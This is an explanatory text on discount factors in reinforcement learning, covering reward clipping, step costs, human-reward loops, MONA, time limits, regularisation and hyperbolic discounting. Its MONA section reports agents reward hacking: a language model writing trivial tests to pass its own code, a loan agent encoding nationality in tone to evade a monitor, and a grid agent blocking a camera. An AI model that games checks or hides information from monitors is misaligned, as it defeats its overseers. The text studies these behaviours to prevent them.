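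If that explanation is right, clipping hid the fact that the discount factor was too low for the game. The unclipped rewards made a large near gain attractive, and γ discounted the reward lost later too heavily for the loss to deter the agent. Training the Pop-Art agent again at a higher γ would test this, but the comparison did not include such a run.

In some games, the agent seems more likely to have failed to learn than to have pursued different goals. In Star Gunner, the score fell from 60,142 to 589, below the 664 points of an agent that plays at random. The Pop-Art agent also scored slightly below random play in Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor. An agent that sensibly pursued slightly different goals would be unlikely to score this low, and a preference for near rewards is a poor description of an agent that earns almost none.

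In a later comparison on the same 57 games, clipping did significantly better overall than Pop-Art. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took an agent of a different design and replaced several hand-tuned components with ones that adapt during training, including Pop-Art in place of clipping. Pop-Art again did much better on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy. An agent that learned from the raw rewards without either method did very badly.

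Hessel and colleagues conclude that clipping does more than control the size of updates. In many Atari games, scoring frequently is a good proxy for scoring highly, and it may be easier to learn. They leave open whether the gap comes from clipping's possible side effects on exploration or on risk-taking. Their comparison also isolates the reward less cleanly than the earlier one, because both versions adjusted γ during training and could have settled on different values.

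They then tested their adaptive agent, without further tuning, on 28 simulated control tasks, where it clearly beat an agent with the usual Atari components. This is good evidence for adaptive components in general but little evidence about whether clipping distorts the objective, because rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, and clipping them to between −1 and 1 changes nothing.

### Step costs in tasks that can end

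In a task that can end, a per-step penalty like the maze robot's −1 can make an agent look impatient even if it does not discount future rewards.

An agent with γ = 1 and a penalty of 0.15 per step will choose a reward of 1 after one step over a reward of 2 after eleven steps, because the first returns 0.85 in total and the second 0.35. An observer who overlooked the step penalty would infer a γ below 0.933.

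Multiplying only the goal rewards by ten reverses the choice. The sooner option now leaves 9.85 and the later one 18.35. Multiplying the step cost by ten as well would give 8.5 and 3.5, and the agent would go back to the sooner option. The rewards have to be large relative to the price of time. At γ = 1, the agent waits when

r_L − r_S > c·(d_L − d_S),

where c is the cost per step. The difference between the rewards matters here, whereas under discounting alone only their ratio matters. In the example, the later option offers 1 more for ten extra steps, so the agent waits only if a step costs less than 0.1.

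When γ is below 1, a step cost and discounting reinforce each other. The discounted cost of d steps is c·γ·(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and subtracting it from the discounted goal reward gives

γ^d·(r + K) − K, with K = c·γ/(1 − γ).

The final K is the same for both options, so it does not affect the choice. The other K is added to each goal reward before discounting, which favours the sooner option. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.15, K is 14.85, so the agent in effect compares 15.85 after one step with 16.85 after eleven. The later amount is about 6 per cent larger, but it would have to be nearly 11 per cent larger to make up for the extra discounting. The agent therefore takes the sooner option, although it would wait if c were zero.

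All of this depends on the task ending when the agent collects its reward. If the task ran for eleven steps whatever the agent did, both options would incur the full penalty of 1.65, leaving −0.65 and 0.35, and the agent would wait. The agent's choice also depends on the other ways the task can end. Suppose the only goal pays 1 after eleven steps, and the agent can instead fail after one step for a reward of 0. With γ = 1, reaching the goal is worth −0.65 and failing is worth −0.15. The agent therefore chooses to fail, and an observer could easily mistake this for an inability to plan eleven steps ahead.

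### Positive circuits

A bonus for every step has the opposite effect and can keep an agent from ever finishing. If each step pays 0.15 and the goal pays 1 and ends the task, an agent that wanders forever collects a discounted total of 0.15/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.85.

People who train agents by hand tend to create such a bonus unintentionally in tasks with a goal. In Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, a person watches the agent move and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. A model trained on this feedback predicts how much reward the person would give for each action in each state, and the agent learns from these predictions.

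Knox and Stone noticed that people give mostly positive reward. They suspected that this produces "positive circuits", repeatable sequences of actions that bring more reward than punishment each time.

An agent one step from its goal may step back and forth forever instead of finishing if its discount factor γ is high enough. If the trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and takes away 0.5 for every step back, finishing is worth 1 and the endless loop is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). The agent finishes at γ = 0.7, where the loop is worth 0.39, but never finishes at γ = 0.9, where the loop is worth 2.11. The switch comes at γ ≈ 0.82. If the trainer took away a full 1 for a step back, the loop would have a negative value at any γ below 1. Potential-based shaping similarly avoids such loops by offsetting the reward for stepping forward with a penalty for stepping back.

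An agent caught in this kind of loop values distant rewards, and it stays because the loop supplies reward indefinitely. It may look short-sighted because it keeps collecting small rewards and never reaches the goal. Raising γ makes the loop more attractive, while lowering γ corrects the agent's behaviour without fixing the faulty reward.

Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route takes 19 moves. They varied only the discount factor, from 0 to 1. The robots did better at lower discount factors. At high ones, the trainers who succeeded gave more punishment than those who failed. Two thirds of all trainers created at least one positive circuit, a loop of moves whose rewards add up to more than zero, so an agent that fully optimised their rewards at a discount factor of 1 would never have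 reached the water.

This may explain why researchers whose agents learned from people tended to use low discount factors (γ), a habit they had not remarked on. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected the discount factors from earlier projects of this kind. Most had used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own earlier method used 0, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept about 13 per cent of its weight. Nobody had found out why a low γ worked in these projects.

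The better fix was to change how the task ends. In a second version, reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, so finishing no longer stops the rewards. In the invented example, an agent that keeps heading for the goal now earns 1 at every step, while the back-and-forth loop earns an average of 0.25, so heading for the goal is better at every γ. Knox and Stone found much the same with real trainers. Performance was generally high and did not depend on the discount factor for any γ below 1.

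Their agent with γ = 0.99 was, to their knowledge, the first to learn successfully from human reward while giving substantial weight to future reward. Such an agent can learn where the goal is, whereas one with a low discount factor learns only which moves the trainer likes. Their agent also coped better when the environment changed and could find routes better than any the trainer knew.

These results come from small tasks where the agent could recalculate the value of every state about forty times per step, which isn't possible in larger problems. When Knox and Stone restricted most of the updates to states near the agent, performance fell, apparently because the excess of positive reward caused trouble again. Restarting the task therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

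### Approval that anticipates the future

The low discount factors in these projects are better justified by the trainer's foresight than by the original reason. A trainer who approves of a step because it leads towards the goal has already taken the future into account. Knox and Stone note that at γ = 0 a model of the trainer's reward also serves as a model of each action's value, so the agent does not need to look ahead.

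Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this into a deliberate training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, train an agent to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval,

with nothing added for later steps. This is the same as setting γ to 0. The approval comes from an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

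In the earlier choice between 1 now and 2 after ten steps, an agent with γ = 0 values the later reward at 0 and takes the 1. If the overseer adds an immediate approval reward of 2 for setting out towards the later reward, the agent sets out, because 2 is more than 1. An observer who counted only the original rewards would infer from that choice that γ is above 0.933, when it is actually 0.

In principle, an agent can perform just as well when its foresight comes from the reward instead of γ. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent acts optimally in the original task if the approval equals the expected future return under the best policy, because the agent then maximises immediate reward plus the value of the next state, as a far-sighted agent does. An overseer who could supply this approval would already know how to solve the task, but a weaker result holds for any expert. If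 the approval reflects the returns that the expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

Training an agent one step at a time is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. In some hacks, an early action sets up a later reward. An agent trained this way gets no credit for the early action, so training does not encourage it to learn the hack, even if the overseer would not have recognised it.

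### Three experiments with a one-step horizon

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model learned to write tests.

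After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times over. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high training reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the separate tests.

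In the second experiment, the model summarised simulated loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one based only on its summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.4.

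The ordinary agent exceeded that level without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same facts more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers switched the stated nationality and nothing else, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 with or without the switch. The monitor mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone.

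Both experiments hold the reward fixed and vary the horizon, so they cleanly test what a longer horizon adds. They are weaker evidence that approval can provide foresight, because each task has only two steps and the approval covered little more than whether the tests were correct or nationality was absent. No reward encouraged broad tests, so the MONA model's better tests presumably came partly from the language model's existing abilities.

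The third experiment varied both the horizon and the approval. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The step penalty is too small to discourage this, since the reward for a second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps and an episode lasts at most 50.

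Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from the value function of an agent that does the task as intended, and added varying amounts of random noise. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed one box into the hole and stopped. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. As the approval became noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and without any approval they needed a longer horizon to do it at all. The task takes several moves, so the foresight in the one-step agent's behaviour must come from the reward.

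### Costs and objections

A one-step agent can only be as far-sighted as its overseer allows. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would have had no reason to approve the move, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. They therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour people could still mostly detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people might not be able to judge.

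MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to win the overseer's approval by misleading them. The designer has to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and it is uncertain how small that is for a very capable system.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, raised by Richard Ngo in 2020, that a model trained on a short horizon may still learn to plan and then pursue long-term aims of its own. Their theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only what the training rewards. A longer horizon also does not always produce higher returns. They construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

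Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion but did not settle on any, so MONA had no hack to prevent.

The overseer's approval must also be a prediction of an action's consequences, not a measurement of them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a measurement. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. In the extreme case, an overseer who plays out the whole episode and uses the final result as approval is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward then makes the agent favour distant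 outcomes even though γ is still 0.

The approval and the discount factor therefore have to match. Suppose a designer assumes that a MONA agent with γ = 0 is short-sighted and raises γ to 0.99 without removing the approval. The agent can have a reward of 1 now or 0.5 after ten steps, and the overseer gives an approval of 0.5 for each of the nine moves that lead to the later reward. At γ = 0, the agent correctly takes the 1. At γ = 0.99, the nine approvals and the later reward have a discounted total of 4.78, so the agent waits ten steps for an outcome half as good.

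## When learned behaviour does not match the discount factor

An agent's discount factor and rewards determine which choice is best for it, but training does not always produce an agent that makes that choice. The agent may take the sooner option even when the later one has the higher discounted value. It may also give up reward now for reward later even when γ is 0. Anyone who attributes either choice to discounting or reward design alone will misidentify the cause.

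### A chain where every discount factor favours the same choice

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which the best policy is the same at any γ above 0. Fifty states form a line with an exit at each end. The agent chooses left or right in each state, but with a fixed probability it moves the other way. The left exit gives a positive reward, the right exit gives a negative one, and all other moves give zero. The best policy is therefore to choose left in every state. A learned policy scored 1 if it did so and 0 otherwise.

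The agent estimated values with tile coding, which covers the line with overlapping tiles and learns one weight for each tile. Tiles one state wide give every state its own estimate, while tiles two, three or five states wide make neighbouring states share weights, so updating one state also changes its neighbours' estimates. The tiles overlapped so that the weights could represent any value function exactly. The researchers also updated every action in every state in turn, for more than 100,000 rounds, so that poor exploration could not affect the result.

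The agent did well at every discount factor with the narrowest tiles. With wider tiles, its final performance dropped sharply when γ was below a certain threshold, and this threshold was higher for wider tiles.

This failure is easy to misdiagnose. A designer who sees the agent miss the reward on the left may raise γ, and the agent will start going left once γ passes the threshold. The designer would then conclude that the agent had discounted the reward too heavily, even though going left was already the best policy at the old γ.

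### Uneven action gaps

A common explanation for such failures is that a low γ makes the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, too small for the agent to learn reliably. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this by multiplying all rewards, and therefore all action gaps, by 100. If small gaps were the problem, the agent should then have performed well at lower discount factors, but its performance barely changed.

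They also tested whether the gaps were too small relative to the values. They added a reward of 100·(1 − γ) to every move within the chain and 100 to every exit, which raises every action's value by exactly 100. The gaps stayed the same size but became much smaller relative to the values. If that were the problem, performance should have dropped, but again it barely changed.

Their alternative explanation is that a low γ makes the gaps very uneven across states. To see how uneven, consider a simpler chain in which the left exit gives a reward of 1, the right exit gives none, and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. In a state n moves from the left exit, going left has value γ^(n−1) and going right first has value γ^(n+1).

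| γ | Gap 1 move from the exit | Gap 49 moves from the exit | Ratio of the two gaps | Gap between logarithms, in both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.0123 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0012 | 157 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.39 |

Lowering γ widens the gap near the exit, but the gap almost disappears far from it. Multiplying all rewards by 100 does not change the ratio between the two gaps, which fits the result of the first test.

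The last column suggests a remedy. If the agent learns the logarithms of the values, the gap is the same in both states. Van Seijen and colleagues built this into Q-learning, a standard method that repeatedly moves an action's estimated value towards the reward received plus γ times the value of the best next action. Their version stores

c·ln(value + γ^k) + d,

where c and d set the scale and starting point. The small constant γ^k avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and it also limits how far away a reward can be before the agent loses track of it, at roughly k steps.

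When outcomes are random, averaging their logarithms underestimates the value, so Van Seijen and colleagues' method does part of the averaging on ordinary values first. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the method learns gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains. They proved that it converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning under standard conditions. Taking the logarithm of each reward would change what the agent should maximise, but this method changes only how the agent learns.

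On the original chain, the new method worked at low discount factors with wide tiles too. This is good evidence that the values were hard to learn, and it supports the uneven-gap explanation but doesn't settle it. In the full chain, the gaps in the estimates of losses remained uneven, yet the agent did well. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces errors of similar size in all states, while errors must be much smaller in states with tiny gaps. They say this needs further experiments.

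They also added the method to DQN, the Atari agent, and compared the modified and original versions on 55 games. In tuning on six games, the best γ was 0.96 for the modified version and 0.99 for the original, or effective horizons of 25 and 100 decisions. Much lower values, such as 0.5, did not help.

A lower γ can be useful even when the designer cares about the total score. In one task, the agent has 12 steps to collect a small object and a large one. The best policy under a high γ goes for the large object first and runs out of time, while the best policy under a low γ takes the small one on the way and collects both.

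### Rewards the agent has not found

In ordinary training, an agent learns only from what it encounters. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the agent starts with no information about which actions yield the most reward, and has to explore to find those that yield reward in the short and long term.

Suppose a reward of 2 lies at the end of ten moves, and at each move the agent can instead take a reward of 1 and end the episode. With γ = 0.99, it should make all ten moves and collect the 2. An agent that chooses between the two actions at random reaches the 2 in only about one episode in 1,024, but it finds the 1 almost immediately. Once it has learned to prefer the 1 in every state, it may try the other action only 5 per cent of the time. It would then reach the 2 about once in ten trillion episodes.

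Raising γ or increasing the distant reward does not help an agent that has never received that reward. The designer has to change how the agent explores, for instance by starting some episodes near that reward.

### Time limits mistaken for endings

Designers often cut training into short episodes so that the agent starts from many different states. If an episode ends because the agent has reached a goal, no more reward can follow, so the program should count the future as 0. If it ends only because time has run out, the future still has value, so the program should add γ times the estimated value of the last state, as it does after any other step. A common mistake is to count the future as 0 in both cases.

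*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect of this mistake in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and training episodes stop after at most three steps. An agent trained with the mistake heads for the closest goal, whereas an agent trained without it heads for the goal worth 50.

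The mistake acts like extra discounting. In their calculation, an agent that is not next to a goal counts the value of the next cell only two thirds of the time, because the remaining moves run into the time limit. The value of a cell is then

−1 + (2/3)·0.99·(value of the best neighbouring cell),

so the agent behaves as if γ were 0.66. Take a cell one move from the goal worth 20 and five moves from the goal worth 50. Going to the nearer goal is worth 19. Going to the farther one is worth 43.1 when the program handles the time limit correctly, but only 6.9 when it does not. A designer who checks the configuration file will still find a γ of 0.99.

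If the task itself lasts only three steps, an agent is right to ignore a goal five moves away. Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains in such tasks, so that it can also learn to recognise when no goal is within reach. If the task has no real time limit, short training episodes need not make an agent short-sighted. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, handling the time limits correctly, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

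The way episodes end can also hide a low γ. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that γ does not affect how policies rank if all episodes have the same length and the only reward comes at the end. The delay before the reward is then the same for every policy, so an agent with γ = 0.5 can look as patient as one with γ = 0.99.

If success ends the episode early, γ matters again. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 for success, a plan that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at step 10 has an expected return of 0.72, while a plan that always succeeds at step 50 has an expected return of 0.61. The second plan would be better if both plans received the reward at step 50.

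### A low γ as a statistical choice

Designers sometimes deliberately train an agent with a lower γ than the task calls for. With little data, the agent can only roughly estimate what its actions lead to, and the errors in those estimates can add up when it plans far ahead. Lowering γ can reduce their effect. It is a form of regularisation, a term for methods that keep a model from fitting noise in its data.

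*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that explains part of the benefit of a lower γ. Lowering γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal, which leaves less room for overfitting. This helps more when the dataset is smaller. According to Rathnam and colleagues, designers commonly use a reduced γ, or even a γ of 0, in mobile health, medicine and education.

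Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact equivalence for temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning's way of updating estimates. Lowering γ has the same effect as keeping the task's own γ and penalising the square of each estimated value, once the designer has adjusted the reward scale and learning rate. The weight of the penalty is

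(γ_task − γ) / (2γ).

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to adding a penalty with a weight of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 to adding one with a weight of 0.49. In 1,000 randomly generated grid problems, a lower γ gave more accurate estimates of the values at γ = 0.99 when data were scarce. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another.

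Rathnam and colleagues consider an agent that estimates from data where each action leads and then plans with those estimates. They prove that lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives this agent the same optimal policy as keeping γ at 0.99 and assuming a 9.1 per cent chance, at every step, of a jump to a state that does not depend on what the agent did. The possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the future affects the agent's choice only through the remaining 90.9 per cent chance that no jump occurs.

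This assumption fits poorly when different actions lead to very different states. It also has the most influence on actions the agent already has plenty of data about. In the same example, lowering γ acts like adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action with 1,000 observations gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with ten gets only one, even though its estimate is much less reliable. Rathnam and colleagues found that adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action worked better than lowering γ.

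Whether a lower γ helps also depends on the source of the data. In an earlier paper, Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, the agent moves along a line with an average reward of 0.10 at one end and 1 at the other. A lower γ helped when the data came from random actions, but the benefit disappeared as more of the data came from the optimal policy.

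In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) separate two sources of error. A short horizon introduces bias because the agent neglects later consequences, while an inaccurate model introduces variance. If actions have no effect on which state comes next, ignoring the future causes no bias. Their results also suggest that a short horizon may reduce performance less when the agent cannot observe the full state, provided it can still choose well from what it observes. The bounds depend on the true environment, which the designer rarely knows, so they are more useful as a guide than as a way to calculate γ.

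An agent trained this way does discount steeply, and its γ explains why it takes the sooner option. But raising γ without collecting more data could make the agent worse, even at obtaining distant rewards.

### When the algorithm uses two discount factors

Some programs do not apply the configured γ consistently. Actor-critic methods train a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. In theory, both should use the same discount factor, and the actor's update at step t should include a weight of γ^t so that later decisions count for less than early ones.

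*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners usually leave out this weight and discount only in the critic. The critic's γ still limits how much later rewards count when an action is evaluated, but the actor's update weights early and late decisions equally. Zhang and colleagues describe the question of what such an algorithm optimises as an open problem.

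One study tested PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, on six simulated robot tasks where the goal was to maximise undiscounted total reward. The best γ for the critic was always below 1, partly because discounting reduces random variation in the returns the critic learns from. The study also found evidence that a long horizon makes it harder for the neural network to learn useful features. Giving the critic extra data at γ = 1 significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks, while extra data at γ = 0.99 generally did no harm.

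### Far-sighted behaviour at γ = 0

Training can also make an agent look more far-sighted than its discount factor implies. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the data they will receive later. For example, a news recommender can make its predictions more accurate by learning what its users like or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" if training does not lead the system to act on the incentive.

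Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Agents trained at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always defected.

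The result changed when the researchers added an outer training loop called population-based training. This method trains many agents side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it compares their latest rewards and replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of agents from the best 20 per cent. It also adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's training still used γ = 0. Larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons made cooperation more common.

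### Selection across training intervals

The discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts when an agent updates its own policy. The outer loop compares the rewards that agents have obtained, which depend partly on their earlier actions. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy cooperators even though each agent's own updates favour defecting. An observer who saw only the surviving agents would infer a γ above 0.5.

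A mismatch between learned behaviour and the discount factor can also arise across episodes. Suppose a developer trains several agents at γ = 0 and keeps the one with the highest total reward over whole episodes. No agent receives credit during training for setting up a later reward, but the developer may still select one that happens to do so. Population-based training is a stronger version of this selection because it repeats it many times during training and copies the selected agents' learned parameters.

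Krueger and colleagues found that some agents still cooperated when the outer loop compared them after every step, so selection over a longer period does not explain all of their results. In one example, five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector gets −0.5 because it defected before, while the copy gets 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. The outer loop then replaces the original defector with a copy of the newer one, so defection does not spread.

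Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, they used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, which supports the explanation based on a longer period of selection. In the second, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0, and the agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs.

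Q-learning can make this mistake because an agent tends to repeat its actions. It mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its average reward for defecting can therefore be no higher than its average for cooperating, even though defecting earns 0.5 more after either previous action. The agents made this mistake only when they started in a cooperative state with one artificial memory of mutual defection. Otherwise, they always learned to defect.

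Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that when one agent cooperates, another gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to near the level seen without an outer loop, although agents in small populations with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, context swapping prevented the agents from settling on cooperation.

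The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both users' interests and how often they returned. Population-based training improved predictions faster in this simulation but also made users change faster. This shows that an outer loop can increase such effects without any change to the measure of performance. Because the researchers built the effects into the simulation, it does not show how often real recommenders change their users.

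The same risk could apply to MONA. If developers trained many MONA agents and kept those with the highest rewards over whole episodes, they could select for the multi-step hacks that the one-step training was meant to discourage.

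## Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Every agent described so far discounts exponentially, including those whose training made them behave as if γ were higher or lower than its configured value. An agent may instead discount by a rule that no single γ can describe. The best-known such rule is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers first proposed to explain the choices of people and animals.

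### The two discount functions

Exponential discounting weights a reward at delay t by γ^t, while hyperbolic discounting weights it by 1/(1+kt), where k is positive. A larger k means steeper discounting.

| Delay in steps | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weight at k = 1 | Share of weight lost over the next step at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 25% |
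| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0099 | 1% |

Both agents halve a reward's weight over the first step of delay. The exponential agent halves it again with each further step, while the hyperbolic agent reduces it by a progressively smaller fraction. At a delay of 100 steps, the hyperbolic agent reduces the weight by about 1% per step, the same rate as an exponential agent with γ = 0.99.

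An observer who fits an exponential model to a hyperbolic agent will get a discount factor that depends on the delays in the test. With k = 1, the agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and 3 after two steps, 11 after ten steps or 101 after a hundred. The implied per-step discount factors are 0.577, 0.787 and 0.955.

### Preference reversal

Suppose the agent with k = 1 can have a reward of 1 now or 2 after two steps. The later reward is worth 2/3, so the agent takes the immediate reward. If both rewards move five steps further away, the sooner one is worth 1/6 and the later one 2/8, so the agent prefers the later one. The preference switches at an added delay of one step, where both rewards are worth 0.5.

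An exponential agent cannot switch in this way, because the extra steps multiply both values by γ^5. The later reward is worth 0.72 times as much as the sooner one at γ = 0.6 and 1.28 times as much at γ = 0.8, however far away the pair is.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of the later reward's weight to the sooner reward's weight rises towards 1 as both rewards move further away, so the agent eventually prefers the larger, later reward at any k. Adding the same delay to both rewards can switch the agent's preference from the sooner one to the later one, but never back.

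A reversal is informative because a different reward function can explain it only if the rewards depend on when they arrive. An observer who assumes exponential discounting infers from the first choice that γ is below 0.707 and from the second that it is above 0.707. Assuming a different size for the later reward shifts this threshold equally for both choices, so the contradiction remains.

### Time consistency

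The agent's preference can also change just because time passes. Offered a reward of 1 in five steps or a reward of 2 later than that, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 2. Five steps later, the reward of 1 is available immediately, and the agent takes it if it still measures delay from the present. A discount function is time-consistent if the passage of time never changes which of two reward sequences the agent prefers.

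*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 result. If a reward's weight depends only on its delay from the present, the discount function is time-consistent exactly when it is proportional to γ^t.

Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, one further step of delay removes 50 per cent of a reward's weight when the reward is immediate, but only 14 per cent when it is five steps away. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.5 one step later therefore prefers the smaller reward when it is immediate (1 against 0.75) and the larger one when the smaller is five steps away (0.214 against 0.167). Whenever two steps remove different shares of the weight, some pair of rewards will produce a reversal like this. Only exponential discounting removes the same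 share at every step, so it is the only rule that rules out such reversals.

Strotz's result does not cover discounting rules that depend on the date. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, describe power discounting, which gives a reward at time t the weight t^(−β), counting t from the start of the agent's life. With β = 2, waiting from time 10 to time 11 reduces a reward's weight by 17 per cent, while waiting from time 100 to time 101 reduces it by 2 per cent. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but it still keeps its plans because the relative weights of two fixed dates never change.

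### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent that discounts by 1/(1+t) and can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1. After buying, the agent can go home, for a reward of 0, or exercise, for a reward of −16. The benefits of exercising come one step later and have a reward of 30.

At the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

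With hyperbolic discounting, an agent can prefer one policy at the start and a different policy one step later, so "the best policy" doesn't have a single meaning as it does with exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate therefore define three kinds of policy.

A resolute policy carries out the plan that looked best at the start. A naïve policy picks the plan that looks best at each step and takes that plan's first action, without accounting for the chance that it may later abandon the plan. A sophisticated policy correctly predicts its own later choices and takes the best action given those choices.

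| Policy | Behaviour | Value seen from the start | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | 1 | 13 |
| Naïve | Buys, then goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 | 0 |

Only the naïve agent's behavior distinguishes it from an exponential agent. With the same rewards, an exponential agent buys the membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and goes home at once if γ is below that. It never buys the membership and then leaves it unused, because a plan that is worth the price of membership must also be worth carrying out afterwards. An observer who watched the sophisticated agent go home could easily mistake it for an exponential agent with a low γ.

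Less discounting or a larger reward would remove the conflict. All three agents would exercise if either k fell below 0.875 or the reward for enjoying the benefits rose above 32.

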